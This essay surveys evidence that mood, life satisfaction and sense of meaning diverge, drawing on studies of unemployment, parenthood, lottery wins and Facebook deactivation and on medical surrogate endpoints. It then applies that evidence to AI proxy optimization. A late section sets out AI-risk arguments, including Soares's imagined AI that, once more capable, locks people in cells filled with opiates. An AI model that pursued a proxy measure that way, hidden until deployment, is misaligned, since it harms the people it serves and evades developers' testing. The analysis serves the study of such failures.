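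Part of the difference in weights comes from timing. Gallup asked about headaches, company and feelings on the previous day, whereas the ladder question isn't limited to any period. Chronic headaches might affect ladder scores more than a single bad day does. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because stress can bring on a headache and unhappy people may avoid company.

On weekends, people felt better and their stress fell sharply, but their ladder scores didn't change. This difference is harder to attribute to personality, which doesn't change from Friday to Saturday. The ladder was designed to measure how people judge their lives regardless of whether they have the day off, and it apparently does.

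The result for college degrees is less certain. American graduates placed themselves higher on the ladder than non-graduates and reported more stress. But Kahneman and Deaton's analysis separated incomes only into those above and below $4,000 a month, so these differences may partly reflect graduates' higher incomes within each group. Hoang and Knabe controlled for income more precisely in the British survey and found that people with degrees were slightly less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed their days slightly less.

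### Unemployment

Unemployed people judge their lives much more harshly than employed people do, but their days may be about as pleasant. Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region of Germany. Average life satisfaction was 7.1 out of 10 for the employed and 4.6 for the unemployed. Respondents also reconstructed the previous day and rated four positive and four negative feelings during each activity. From the affect balance of each activity, which they call "net affect", the researchers calculated a score for the day:

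daily net affect = sum over all activities of (share of waking time × net affect during the activity)

The result was 4.23 for the employed and 4.24 for the unemployed.

Knabe and colleagues attribute the tie to two effects that cancel out. If the employed had kept their own timetable but felt as the unemployed did during everything except work, their daily score would have been 0.45 lower, because the unemployed enjoyed most activities less. Switching to the timetable of the unemployed would then have raised it by 0.46. The employed spent almost six hours of an average day at work, where their net affect was only 2.72, while the unemployed spent nearly twice as long socialising, which both groups enjoyed. On Sundays, when few people work, the employed felt better than the unemployed.

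The sample may make the unemployed seem happier than they are, because the most miserable may have been the most likely to refuse. Interviewers approached unemployed people in employment offices and paid them €10 to take part, and about 15% agreed. Employed people, whom the researchers contacted by letter and telephone, also rarely agreed.

Hoang and Knabe's representative British survey gives a similar picture, with all three kinds of measure:

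| Measure | Employed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.63 | 6.23 |
| "Worthwhile" question (rescaled to 0 to 10) | 7.77 | 6.80 |
| Average enjoyment over the day (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.47 |

Unemployed people enjoyed weekdays more than employed people did, and both groups enjoyed weekends equally. Once Hoang and Knabe held income and other characteristics constant, the difference in enjoyment almost disappeared, but life satisfaction remained 0.9 points lower for the unemployed. Only 123 people in the sample were unemployed, so the study could have missed a real difference in enjoyment of up to about 0.2 points in either direction.

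Enjoyment may also be the wrong feeling to measure. Hoang and Knabe describe a 2012 study in which Krueger and Mueller used American diaries to study people who had recently lost their jobs. Over the whole day, these people were sadder and in more pain than the employed, but no less happy and no more stressed, and the employed were more often tired. Whether unemployment appears to make people's days worse therefore depends partly on whether researchers ask about enjoyment or sadness.

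These studies compare the unemployed with other people, who may always have felt and thought differently, so following the same people over time is more informative. *Do workers accumulate resources during continuous employment and lose them during unemployment* did this and found that unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.74 standard deviations and emotional well-being by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures the typical spread of scores.) On this evidence, losing a job lowers life satisfaction about twice as much as emotional well-being.

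For *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2022) surveyed German jobseekers every month, starting while they still had jobs but were at high risk of losing them. They compared those who became unemployed with similar people who stayed in work. After mass layoffs and plant closures, life satisfaction fell significantly between the last month of work and the first month without it. They found no immediate effect on feelings, which they measured partly by experience sampling, or on eudaimonic well-being.

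That last result seems to conflict with the British one, in which the unemployed found what they did less worthwhile. The British gap might have existed before people lost their jobs, or it might take years to develop, since many of the British unemployed had been out of work for a long time. The Germans also knew their jobs were at risk, so some of the harm to their mood and sense of purpose could have come before the first interview and not been measured. The most careful comparison had only 89 people in each group, too few to rule out small effects.

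The best argument against a gap between evaluations and feelings comes from a 2012 meta-analysis by Luhmann and colleagues of studies that followed people through life events. As Lawes and colleagues report it, unemployment lowered evaluations by 0.43 standard deviations, and its average effect on feelings was not significantly different. But the individual estimates for feelings ranged from a fall of 1.09 to a rise of 0.66. Lawes and colleagues attribute this range to differences in the people studied, the analysis and the questions, such as whether people reported their feelings in the moment or from memory. Because the results vary so much, we can infer little from their average about any one way of measuring feelings.

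Feelings may also recover sooner than life satisfaction. Hoang and Knabe describe a 2017 German study by von Scheve and colleagues in which unemployment harmed people's emotions only in the short run, although Lawes and colleagues describe the same study as showing a small but persistent increase in sadness. A review by Diener and colleagues, quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing*, concluded that life satisfaction returns fully to its former level after marriage, but not after unemployment or severe disability, even many years later.

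The effect of unemployment on well-being also depends on a person's job prospects. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025) found, in *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being*, that unemployed people who expected to find work again gained on several measures, such as satisfaction with their leisure, while those with poor prospects had especially large drops in life satisfaction. The gap between feelings and evaluations probably varies a good deal around its average from one unemployed person to the next.

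### Children

In the first day reconstruction study, by Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, employed women rated looking after their children among their least enjoyable activities, along with work and housework. White and Dolan (2009), in *Accounting for the richness of daily activities*, suspected that enjoyment ratings left something out, so they had people rate each part of the previous day for both pleasure and reward. The reward ratings included how far people agreed that the activity was worthwhile and meaningful. Jarrett (2009), in *Maybe having kids is a good idea after all*, reports the results for their 625 participants. Time with children ranked about halfway down a list of 18 activities for pleasure, far below watching television, but for reward it was not far behind work, which came top. Commuting ranked low on both.

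The measures disagree more starkly about work, which ranks low for feelings in nearly every diary study but first for reward in this one. An AI that planned people's weeks to maximize pleasure would cut their working hours and perhaps their time with their children, while one that maximized how rewarding people find their time would protect both. However, the reward ratings may be high partly because people feel they ought to call their children and jobs worthwhile.

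The low pleasure of childcare is less certain than that of work. In the British diaries, employed people rated their enjoyment of childcare at 5.8 out of 7 on average, about the same as television and far above work, at 4.6. In the German study by Knabe and colleagues, employed people felt worse looking after children than watching television, but unemployed people felt better looking after children. Parents who are tired after work may have less fun with their children than parents who have been at home.

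Comparisons of parents with childless people address a different question, because having children affects more than the hours spent on childcare. Hudde and Jacob (2025) studied more than 43,000 European Social Survey respondents aged 18 to 49, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Children give life meaning across all European countries*. Parents found more meaning in life than childless people did across very different groups, but they were not more satisfied with their lives. The University of Cologne, where both researchers work, notes that women of low socio-economic status were less satisfied if they had children. In the Nordic countries, parents scored higher on both measures, so whether the measures disagree depends partly on where parents live and perhaps on how much support they get.

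Another recent study found smaller differences. According to the journalist Eric Dolan (2026), in *New study suggests parenthood increases meaning in life but leaves everyday happiness "largely unchanged"*, having children made little difference to daily happiness or life satisfaction and slightly increased meaning, mainly for women. In the Gallup figures, parents' positive feelings were about average but they had more stress, so a measure that counted only good moods would miss most of the emotional burden.

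Averages may be a poor guide here. Scientific American describes an analysis of German data from 1984 to 2021 in which middle-aged parents and non-parents had the same average well-being, but parents' well-being varied more. Most people also choose whether to have children, and those who expect to find it meaningful are probably more likely to do so. That would produce a gap in meaning between parents and non-parents even if having children had no effect on it.

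### Age

Older Americans do better on every measure in the Gallup survey, but by very different amounts. With income, health and other circumstances held constant, people aged 60 or over stood about a third of a rung higher on the ladder than younger people. They were also about 19 percentage points less likely to report a lot of stress. Kahneman and Deaton note that this fits an earlier analysis by Stone and colleagues (2010), who found much less stress and anger among older people. Positive feelings differed by only about two points, so measuring well-being by happiness and enjoyment would miss most of what changes with age.

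In the British diary data, life satisfaction and daily enjoyment may actually disagree about age. Hoang and Knabe fitted an age curve to each measure, and their figures imply that life satisfaction is lowest at about 45 and daily enjoyment at about 40. Compared with an otherwise similar 25-year-old, a 60-year-old would be about 0.2 points less satisfied with life but enjoy the day very slightly more. The curves are a rough guide, because Hoang and Knabe assumed their general shape in advance and left out retired people.

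Older people in both surveys also belong to an earlier generation. People born in the 1940s may always have reported less stress than people born in the 1970s, and a survey from a single period can't separate that difference from the effect of aging. The Gallup figures also compare older people with younger people in similar health. Because poor health is one of the main effects of aging, this comparison makes old age look better than it is.

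### National wealth

Rich countries do well on life evaluation and less well on some feelings. Kahneman and Deaton report that average life evaluation rises by a similar amount with each doubling of national income per person, in both poor and rich countries. They also compared the United States with about 150 other countries in Gallup's world survey. Americans ranked ninth on the life-evaluation ladder, fifth for happiness and tenth for enjoyment, but only 33rd for smiling and laughing. When countries were ranked from least to most negative feeling, Americans came 69th for sadness, 75th for anger and 89th for worry. Their rate of stress was the fifth highest among 151 countries.

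Other researchers using the same world survey found high levels of stress in rich countries generally, not just in the United States. Diener and colleagues reported in 2010 that material prosperity predicts how people evaluate their lives, while what they call psychosocial prosperity predicts positive feelings. If a government raised incomes in ways that harmed people's social lives, its citizens might therefore report higher ladder scores but enjoy themselves less.

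Comparisons between countries deserve more caution than comparisons within them. A word such as "stress" may not have an exact equivalent in every language, and people in some countries admit to bad feelings more readily than people in others. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in health, religion, family life and much else, and with only about 150 countries to compare, researchers can hold few of these differences constant.

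### The divergences compared

The table below gives the direction of each measure, with a dash where these studies provide no comparable result. "Strength" rates the evidence that the measures disagree, not the evidence that the circumstance causes the disagreement.

| Circumstance | Feelings | Life evaluation | Purpose or meaning | Size of the gap | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
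| Higher income | Slightly better, no different or slightly worse | Better | – | Small: correlations of 0.09 with feelings and 0.17 with satisfaction | Strong for a small gap, weak for a general plateau in feelings |
| Unemployment | Worse or no different | Much worse | Lower in Britain, no immediate fall in Germany | Large: 1.4 to 2.5 points of life satisfaction, with little or no difference in daily feelings | Fairly strong, though a meta-analysis found similar average falls |
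| Having children | More stress, similar positive feelings | Similar, lower for some groups | Higher | Probably small, and absent in Nordic countries | Moderate |
| Time at work, compared with other activities | Low pleasure | – | High reward | Large: near the bottom for pleasure, top for reward | Strong for low pleasure, weaker for high reward |
| Time with children, compared with other activities | Low to fairly high pleasure | – | High reward | Moderate: mid-table for pleasure, near the top for reward | Weak to moderate |
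| Being 60 or over | Much less stress, slightly more positive feelings | Slightly better | – | Large for stress (19 percentage points), small for positive feelings | Moderate, from one very large survey |
| Living in a richer country | More stress, mixed results for positive feelings | Better | – | Uncertain: the US ranks 9th on the ladder but has the 5th-highest stress | Moderate for stress, weak for other feelings |
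| Weekend | Better, with much less stress | No different | – | 14 percentage points of stress, no change on the ladder | Strong |
| Headache or a day alone | Much worse | Worse | – | Over four times the income difference for positive feelings, under one times for the ladder | Moderate, because the questions about feelings covered the same day |
| College degree | More stress in the US, slightly less enjoyment in Britain | Better in the US, slightly worse in Britain | – | Small | Weak |

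## Changes that raise one measure more than another

Surveys show how often people with good moods are also satisfied with their lives. But an AI that advises people chooses between actions, not between users, so its results depend on how much each action changes each measure.

A change can raise one measure of well-being without raising another, even if the two are highly correlated across people. Suppose mood and life satisfaction correlate at 0.9 among an assistant's users, and a new feature raises everyone's mood by one point without changing anyone's life satisfaction. The correlation would still be 0.9, because adding the same amount to every mood score doesn't change the differences between people. Developers who monitored only the correlation would see nothing unusual.

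### Effect correlation

The effect correlation is the correlation between an action's effect on one measure and its effect on another, calculated over the actions available. A survey supplies one pair of numbers for each person, whereas an effect correlation needs one pair for each action. Suppose an assistant can give someone who is unhappy at work five pieces of advice, with these invented effects on two scales from 0 to 10:

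| Advice | Effect on mood | Effect on life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask for a quieter desk | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Ask for more interesting work | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Give up overtime | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Resign | +0.6 | +0.1 |

The effect correlation here is 0.28. An AI that pursued mood would tell the user to resign. That would raise life satisfaction by 0.1, while another option would have raised it by 0.5.

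The effect correlation can differ from the correlation across people because the things that make people differ from one another may not be the things that advice changes. In a simple model, each person's scores have a shared part G, which might reflect temperament or health, and a part specific to each measure:

mood = G + a
life satisfaction = G + b

If G, a and b are independent, with a variance of 0.9 for G and 0.1 each for a and b, the correlation across people is 0.9. Actions also change G, a and b, and if those changes are independent too, and equally variable for a and b, then

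effect correlation = variance of effects on G ÷ (variance of effects on G + variance of effects on a)

If the effects of actions on the shared part, G, vary as much as their effects on each specific part, the effect correlation is 0.5. If the variance of their effects on G is only a quarter as large, the correlation is 0.2. An assistant can't do much about its users' temperaments, so a low figure is plausible for everyday advice. But successful treatment for depression probably improves mood, life satisfaction and sense of purpose together, and over a set of actions like that the effect correlation could exceed the correlation across people. It could also be negative, if most of the actions gave up pleasant evenings for achievements that people are proud of. The effect correlation between mood and life satisfaction therefore depends on which set of actions is considered.

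### Lottery prizes and cash

Richer people are more satisfied with their lives than poorer people, but the two groups differ much less in how they feel. Lotteries can show whether money itself has this uneven effect, because chance decides which players win. In 2016, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini asked 3,334 Swedish lottery players about their well-being, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. The draws took place between 1994 and 2011, and just over 400 players had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $230,000.

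Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than players who had won little or nothing, even ten years later. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but that difference was not statistically significant. These two results don't prove that the prizes affected satisfaction more than happiness, since the true effects could be the same size and one estimate could be noisier. The published article, *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), compares the effects directly and reports that those on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller than the effect on life satisfaction.

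This is the best evidence that a single change can raise an evaluative measure more than other measures, but it is weaker evidence about feelings. The happiness question was "All in all, how happy would you say you are?", which prompts people to judge their lives as much as to report their mood. The mental health index mixed hedonic and eudaimonic elements, combining anxiety, sleep and concentration with feeling important and being able to solve problems. Stockholm University reports that a large win made people much more satisfied with their finances, but not with their health or their relationships with friends and family. People's finances seem to matter more to how they judge their lives than to how happy they say they are.

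Studies of cash transfers have larger samples but provide a less useful comparison. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, with about 117,000 participants. After an average of two years, the transfers had raised subjective well-being by 0.13 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) of 0.09 to 0.18. They had improved mental health by 0.07 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.09). Larger transfers had larger effects.

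The two intervals barely touch, which suggests a real gap. However, the subjective well-being figure pools happiness with life satisfaction, so we can't tell from it whether cash affects one more than the other. The two averages also come from different sets of studies, and a programme that measured only depression may have paid less or reached different people.

### Giving up Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. In a survey at the end, they reported slightly more happiness and life satisfaction than the control group, and slightly less depression and anxiety. An overall index of well-being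 improved by about 0.09 standard deviations.

During the experiment, participants also received text messages asking how they felt at that moment. The effects on these answers were positive but not statistically significant. Here too, the true effects on the two measures could be the same size, so the results don't show that leaving Facebook improves how people remember their month without improving how they feel during it.

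If the gap is real, it could have at least two causes. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, and some may have reported a better month because they expected one. That would affect a survey about the past few weeks more than a question about the present moment. Or deactivation might have changed something that surveys measure and momentary reports miss, such as whether people approve of how they spend their time. Either effect would raise the scores of an AI that pursued survey results, but only the second would improve anyone's life.

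A much larger experiment measured only feelings. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They paid 27% of participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest to deactivate for only the first week, so that everybody went through the same process. Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

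Six weeks without Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations. The reported significance level implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 0.01 to 0.11. Six weeks without Instagram improved the index by 0.041, with an interval of about 0.01 to 0.07, but this result was no longer significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes in the wider study. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one meta-analysis improved people's emotional state by 0.27. The experiment could detect very small changes in feelings, but it didn't measure life satisfaction or purpose, so it can't show whether those changed more, less or in the opposite direction.

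The 2025 study is also evidence for using experiments rather than surveys. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. A developer who estimated an AI's effects by comparing heavy users with light users could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong, and the error could differ between measures.

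Very few experiments measure all three kinds of well-being in the same people. The lottery study has no separate eudaimonic measure, and the largest Facebook experiment covers only one kind. Even an experiment that measured all three would supply only one data point for an effect correlation. To estimate the effect correlation between mood and purpose, for example, researchers would have to test dozens of different actions with the same questionnaires.

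They would also have to test each action on many people. If an experiment happens to put more cheerful people in the treatment group, it will overstate the effect on mood and, because cheerful people also tend to be satisfied with their lives, the effect on life satisfaction too. With 200 people in each group, chance alone typically moves each estimate by about 0.1 standard deviations, which is more than the effect of giving up Facebook. Even if none of the actions had any effect, the estimated effects would correlate across actions about as strongly as the two measures correlate across people. Small experiments would therefore make the measures look as if they respond together, whether or not they do.

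### What people choose

Developers who couldn't decide between measures might rely on users' choices instead. That would work well if people chose whatever they expected to be best for their own well-being. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One of the 13 hypothetical scenarios offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed only 6. Most respondents said which job they would choose and which would be better for their happiness or life satisfaction.

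Choices and predictions agreed 83% of the time. The exceptions mostly went in one direction. Among the students, 23% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, money counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of well-being. Disagreement was greatest over careers, where 35% of students thought following their interests would make them happier but chose the more practical path. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% of answers conflicted, which suggests the method alone doesn't explain the disagreements.

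In the Denver sample, where each person answered about a single measure, choices conflicted with predicted life satisfaction in 11% of cases and with either of two happiness measures in 17%. The students also rated how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Their own happiness predicted their choices far better than anything else, but sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status also mattered when happiness was held constant. Eudaimonic questionnaires measure purpose and control, among other things, so some of the people who seemed to choose against their well-being may have been choosing another kind of well-being.

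The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have encouraged contrasting answers. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average gap between choice and predicted well-being shrank from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

Benjamin (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, working with the same co-authors, turned to a real decision. Graduating medical students in the United States rank the hospital programmes where they would like to spend three to seven years in training, and a matching system designed to reward honest rankings assigns them places. The researchers surveyed 561 students soon after they had submitted their rankings. For each of their top four programmes, students predicted their happiness on a typical day, their life satisfaction and their position on the ladder, and rated nine features of the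 programme. The weights below show how strongly some of these features influenced each ranking:

| Feature | Choice | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Location | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Life seems worthwhile | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
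| Appeal to partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Dividing one weight by another gives the rate at which students would trade two features. Suppose a programme's social life is 10 points worse on the 100-point scale. To make up for this, its location would have to be about 9 points better according to students' choices, 16 points better according to their expected life satisfaction, and over 80 points better according to their expected happiness. (The last figure is very rough, because the weight of location in happiness is small and uncertain.)

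The weights for happiness differed significantly from those for life satisfaction and the ladder, the two evaluative measures, which did not differ significantly from each other. All three differed from the weights in students' choices. Adding expected happiness over the rest of the student's working life and retirement didn't close the gap between happiness and choices, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise only because students accept an unhappy residency for the sake of a happy career.

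The sample may be unusual, since only about 18% of the students contacted completed the survey. Students who had just ranked a programme first may also have rated it highly on every measure, which would make the measures look more alike than they are. The study also collected predictions, so it shows only that people expect the same change to affect their mood and their life satisfaction differently.

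Despite these different weights, the measures often ranked the same programme higher. Excluding ties, the programme a student preferred also had higher expected happiness in 71% of comparisons, higher life satisfaction in 77% and a higher ladder score in 80%. Benjamin and co-authors explain that if one programme has both more prestige and a better social life, any measure that gives positive weight to both will rank it higher, whatever the exact weights. The measures can disagree only when choosing between programmes means trading one good thing for another. In 16% of comparisons, one programme was at least as good as the other on all nine features, and in the rest, good features tended to go together. The ladder also predicted choice better when the programmes were further apart in the student's ranking, with 78% accuracy for first against second and 90% for first against fourth.

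A developer who tested an AI on everyday choices could see the same reassuring agreement. To tell which measure the AI was pursuing, the developer would need test cases in which the measures favour different options, such as a choice between a prestigious programme in a lonely city and an undistinguished one near friends. Training the AI on users' choices wouldn't avoid the problem. An AI trained to predict these students' rankings would give prestige nearly three times the weight it has in the ladder measure, and would favour prestigious programmes even though the students themselves put prestige's effect on daily happiness at zero.

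### When a good marker misleads

Medical researchers have long tried to improve one measure in the hope of improving another. Deaths and heart attacks can take years to accumulate in a trial, so researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which changes sooner and predicts the outcome patients care about. A surrogate endpoint serves the same purpose in a trial as a proxy measure does in an AI.

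In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they often prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. Patients were randomised only after a preliminary phase had confirmed that a drug suppressed their irregular beats. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats (Echt et al., 1991).

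Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*: a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate goes with better outcomes, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, showed that it can happen even when a surrogate meets the standard statistical criteria for a good one. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates*, showed that it requires at least one of three faults, each of which is easy to imagine with mood as the surrogate for life satisfaction:

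- **A harmful direct effect.** The treatment damages the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For Dolan's friend, losing the job could cost more satisfaction than her better mood added.
- **Confounding.** Something else causes both the surrogate and the outcome, and disguises the surrogate's own effect. A sunny temperament might raise both mood and life satisfaction, while extra cheerfulness in itself made people complacent and eventually less satisfied.
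- **A mismatch between people.** The treatment improves the surrogate in some people, but the surrogate matters to the outcome in others.

Average mood can rise while average life satisfaction falls if the people whose mood improves aren't the ones whose satisfaction depends on mood. Suppose some advice raises mood by one point for 70 of 100 users, whose life satisfaction doesn't depend on their mood. It lowers mood by one point for the other 30, whose life satisfaction rises and falls point for point with their mood. Average mood goes up by 0.4 and average life satisfaction goes down by 0.3, even though better mood never makes anyone less satisfied.

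Ruling out the paradox takes assumptions about all three. Let T be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for people who don't, with chance deciding which. Let S be the surrogate, Y the outcome and u a person's background, including whatever influences both S and Y. The treatment can't lower the average outcome if, for every background u:

- P(S > s | T = 1, u) ≥ P(S > s | T = 0, u) for every s, so the treatment shifts the surrogate upwards among people of each background;
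- E(Y | S = s, T = t, u) never falls as s rises, so a higher surrogate never goes with a worse average outcome among similar people who had the same treatment;
- E(Y | S = s, T = 1, u) ≥ E(Y | S = s, T = 0, u), so the treatment does no harm to people whose surrogate is at a given level.

These conditions are enough because we can think of the treatment as acting in two steps. The first step only shifts the surrogate upwards, which can't make the average outcome worse because higher surrogate values never go with worse outcomes. The second step adds any direct effect, which we assume does no harm. Averaging over backgrounds gives the result for everyone.

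None of these conditions involves the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across people, so they can fail when it is 0.9 and hold when it is 0.4. They also guarantee only the direction of the effect. Even if all of them hold, an AI could pick advice that does far less for life satisfaction than the best advice available. The condition about direct harm is especially hard to check from mood ratings, because it concerns differences in life satisfaction among people whose mood is the same. It also has to hold for each treatment separately. A trial showing that one blood pressure drug prevents strokes doesn't prove that the next one has no dangerous side effects, and evidence that exercise improves both mood and life satisfaction is no evidence that resigning does.

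## The argument that the difference stays hidden until optimization is strong

An AI that pursues mood can pass for one that pursues life satisfaction as long as the two favour the same choices, as they usually did for the medical students who ranked hospital programmes. Several writers on AI risk have made parts of an argument that developers would therefore discover the wrong measure late:

1. The measures favour the same option in most ordinary choices.
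2. During development, developers test an AI mostly on ordinary choices.
3. An AI that pursues the wrong measure but optimizes weakly therefore acts almost as its developers intended.
4. The best possible outcomes for each measure lie far outside ordinary life, and there the measures favour very different things.
5. Developers can notice only differences that appear in the cases they examine.

By this argument, developers will notice that an AI is pursuing the wrong measure only once it optimizes strongly. Whether that is too late depends on when the AI starts to do so. If it already optimizes strongly during development, its strange choices could show up in tests. The argument is most worrying for an AI that becomes more capable after testing or gains access to new options on release.

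In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines an AI that cares about making people happy but has a different concept of happiness from its developers. In training, it tells jokes, buys flowers and listens to people who need to talk. Once it is released and more capable, it puts every human in a separate, heavily defended cell and fills them with opiates. Its concept of happiness stays the same throughout. While it is weak, it cannot build the cells, and jokes and flowers increase happiness under either concept.

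Soares contrasts this with an AI that never had a concept of happiness. It wanted a mixture of other things, such as energy and memory, and in training those wants happened to balance in a way that produced behaviour that made people happy. When the AI gains more power, the balance shifts and people's happiness disappears. Such an AI has no proxy measure in the sense used here, so developers would be mistaken to ask which measure of well-being it was pursuing.

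### Why good predictors fail at the extremes

Premise 4 rests partly on a statistical pattern. The highest scorers on one measure are rarely the highest scorers on another, even if the two are closely correlated. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015), an essay first posted on the forum LessWrong in 2014, explains why this happens.

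Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are unrelated. In some large population, about 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are three above. Ten people are too few to expect an exceptionally conscientious one among them, but about 11 of the 500 should be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Those 11 are richer than someone from the group of 10 with average conscientiousness, because 3 + 2 is more than 4 + 0. In the same way, if mood is one of several things that affect life satisfaction, few options will be the very best for mood, and the best option for life satisfaction will probably be one of the many that do slightly less for mood and more for something else.

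Some people would explain the basketball example by a trade-off in which very tall players lose agility. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common, but the wealth example contains none, and the people who rank highest on one measure still don't rank highest on the other.

This supports only a mild version of premise 4. Lewis points out that if you know only two players' heights, you should still bet on the taller one. On this model, an AI that maximized mood would usually miss the best outcome for life satisfaction, but it would still do fairly well.

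The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks the results at the extremes can be much worse than that. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), he applies Lewis's point first to happiness and then to morality. People with the strongest grip still have fairly strong arms. But if somebody turned all the matter in the universe into nervous tissue feeling euphoria, a religious believer would find the result abominable, rather than second best. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the region.

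Developers would have more warning in Lewis's model, where the measures diverge gradually, than in Alexander's, where they match until they split like train lines, so nothing would look wrong before the split. If the divergence is gradual, an AI's advice will first fall slightly short of the best available, and careful developers might detect the shortfall while it is still small.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, takes the most pessimistic view. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that leaving a single component out of human values can remove nearly everything worthwhile from the future. His first example is a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it for ever.

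In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning that might justify such pessimism. Among the limited options available today, those that score well on a slightly wrong goal may also score well on the right one. A very powerful AI would search a far larger set of options, in which the two goals may be unrelated. If so, we should expect the option that scores highest on the wrong goal to be no better on the right one than an option picked at random, and most random arrangements of matter contain nothing of value. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because its defenders would have to say much more about when and why the two goals stop being correlated.

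Measures of well-being seem unlikely to become completely unrelated in this way. A high score on any of them requires somebody to feel good, approve of their life or find it worthwhile, which is better than a random arrangement of matter. This requirement would no longer hold if the AI pursued the recorded scores instead of what people feel and think, since it could fill in the questionnaires itself.

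### The best outcome for feelings

A thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick describes something close to the best possible outcome for feelings. In his 1989 version, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving and being loved in return. You decide whether to enter it for the rest of your life, and once inside you won't remember entering. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated people's reluctance to enter as a decisive objection to hedonism.

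Experiments have since made the objection look weaker. Dan Weijers (2014) found that 84% of participants would stay out of Nozick's machine, but about a third of them gave reasons that ignored the terms of the thought experiment, such as a fear that the machine would break down. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suggests that people are mostly expressing a preference for the life they already have. He therefore asked people to imagine that they were in the machine already and could leave. Other researchers replaced the machine with a pill, or asked people to choose on behalf of a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine:

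| Study | Choice | Share who chose the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine, briefly described | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for life in a maximum security prison | 87% |
| de Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for life as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
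| Weijers | A far more enjoyable life in the machine for Boris, or a real one | 55% |
| Rowland | An equally enjoyable life in the machine for Boris, or a real one | 10% |

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, explains that 13% of de Brigard's participants chose reality when they would have woken up in prison, while half did when they would have woken up in Monaco. The encyclopedia gives the 13% figure for all participants and treats it as evidence of a bias towards the status quo. Rowland also points out that de Brigard's question doesn't remove this bias, because it makes the machine the status quo.

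In Rowland's version, Boris's two lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 participants chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that participants had no option to say the lives were equally good. This probably didn't matter much, since Rowland asked the 73 to explain their choice and only one said the choice made no difference. The studies suggest that most people care about something besides feelings, but that many would give it up for enough pleasure.

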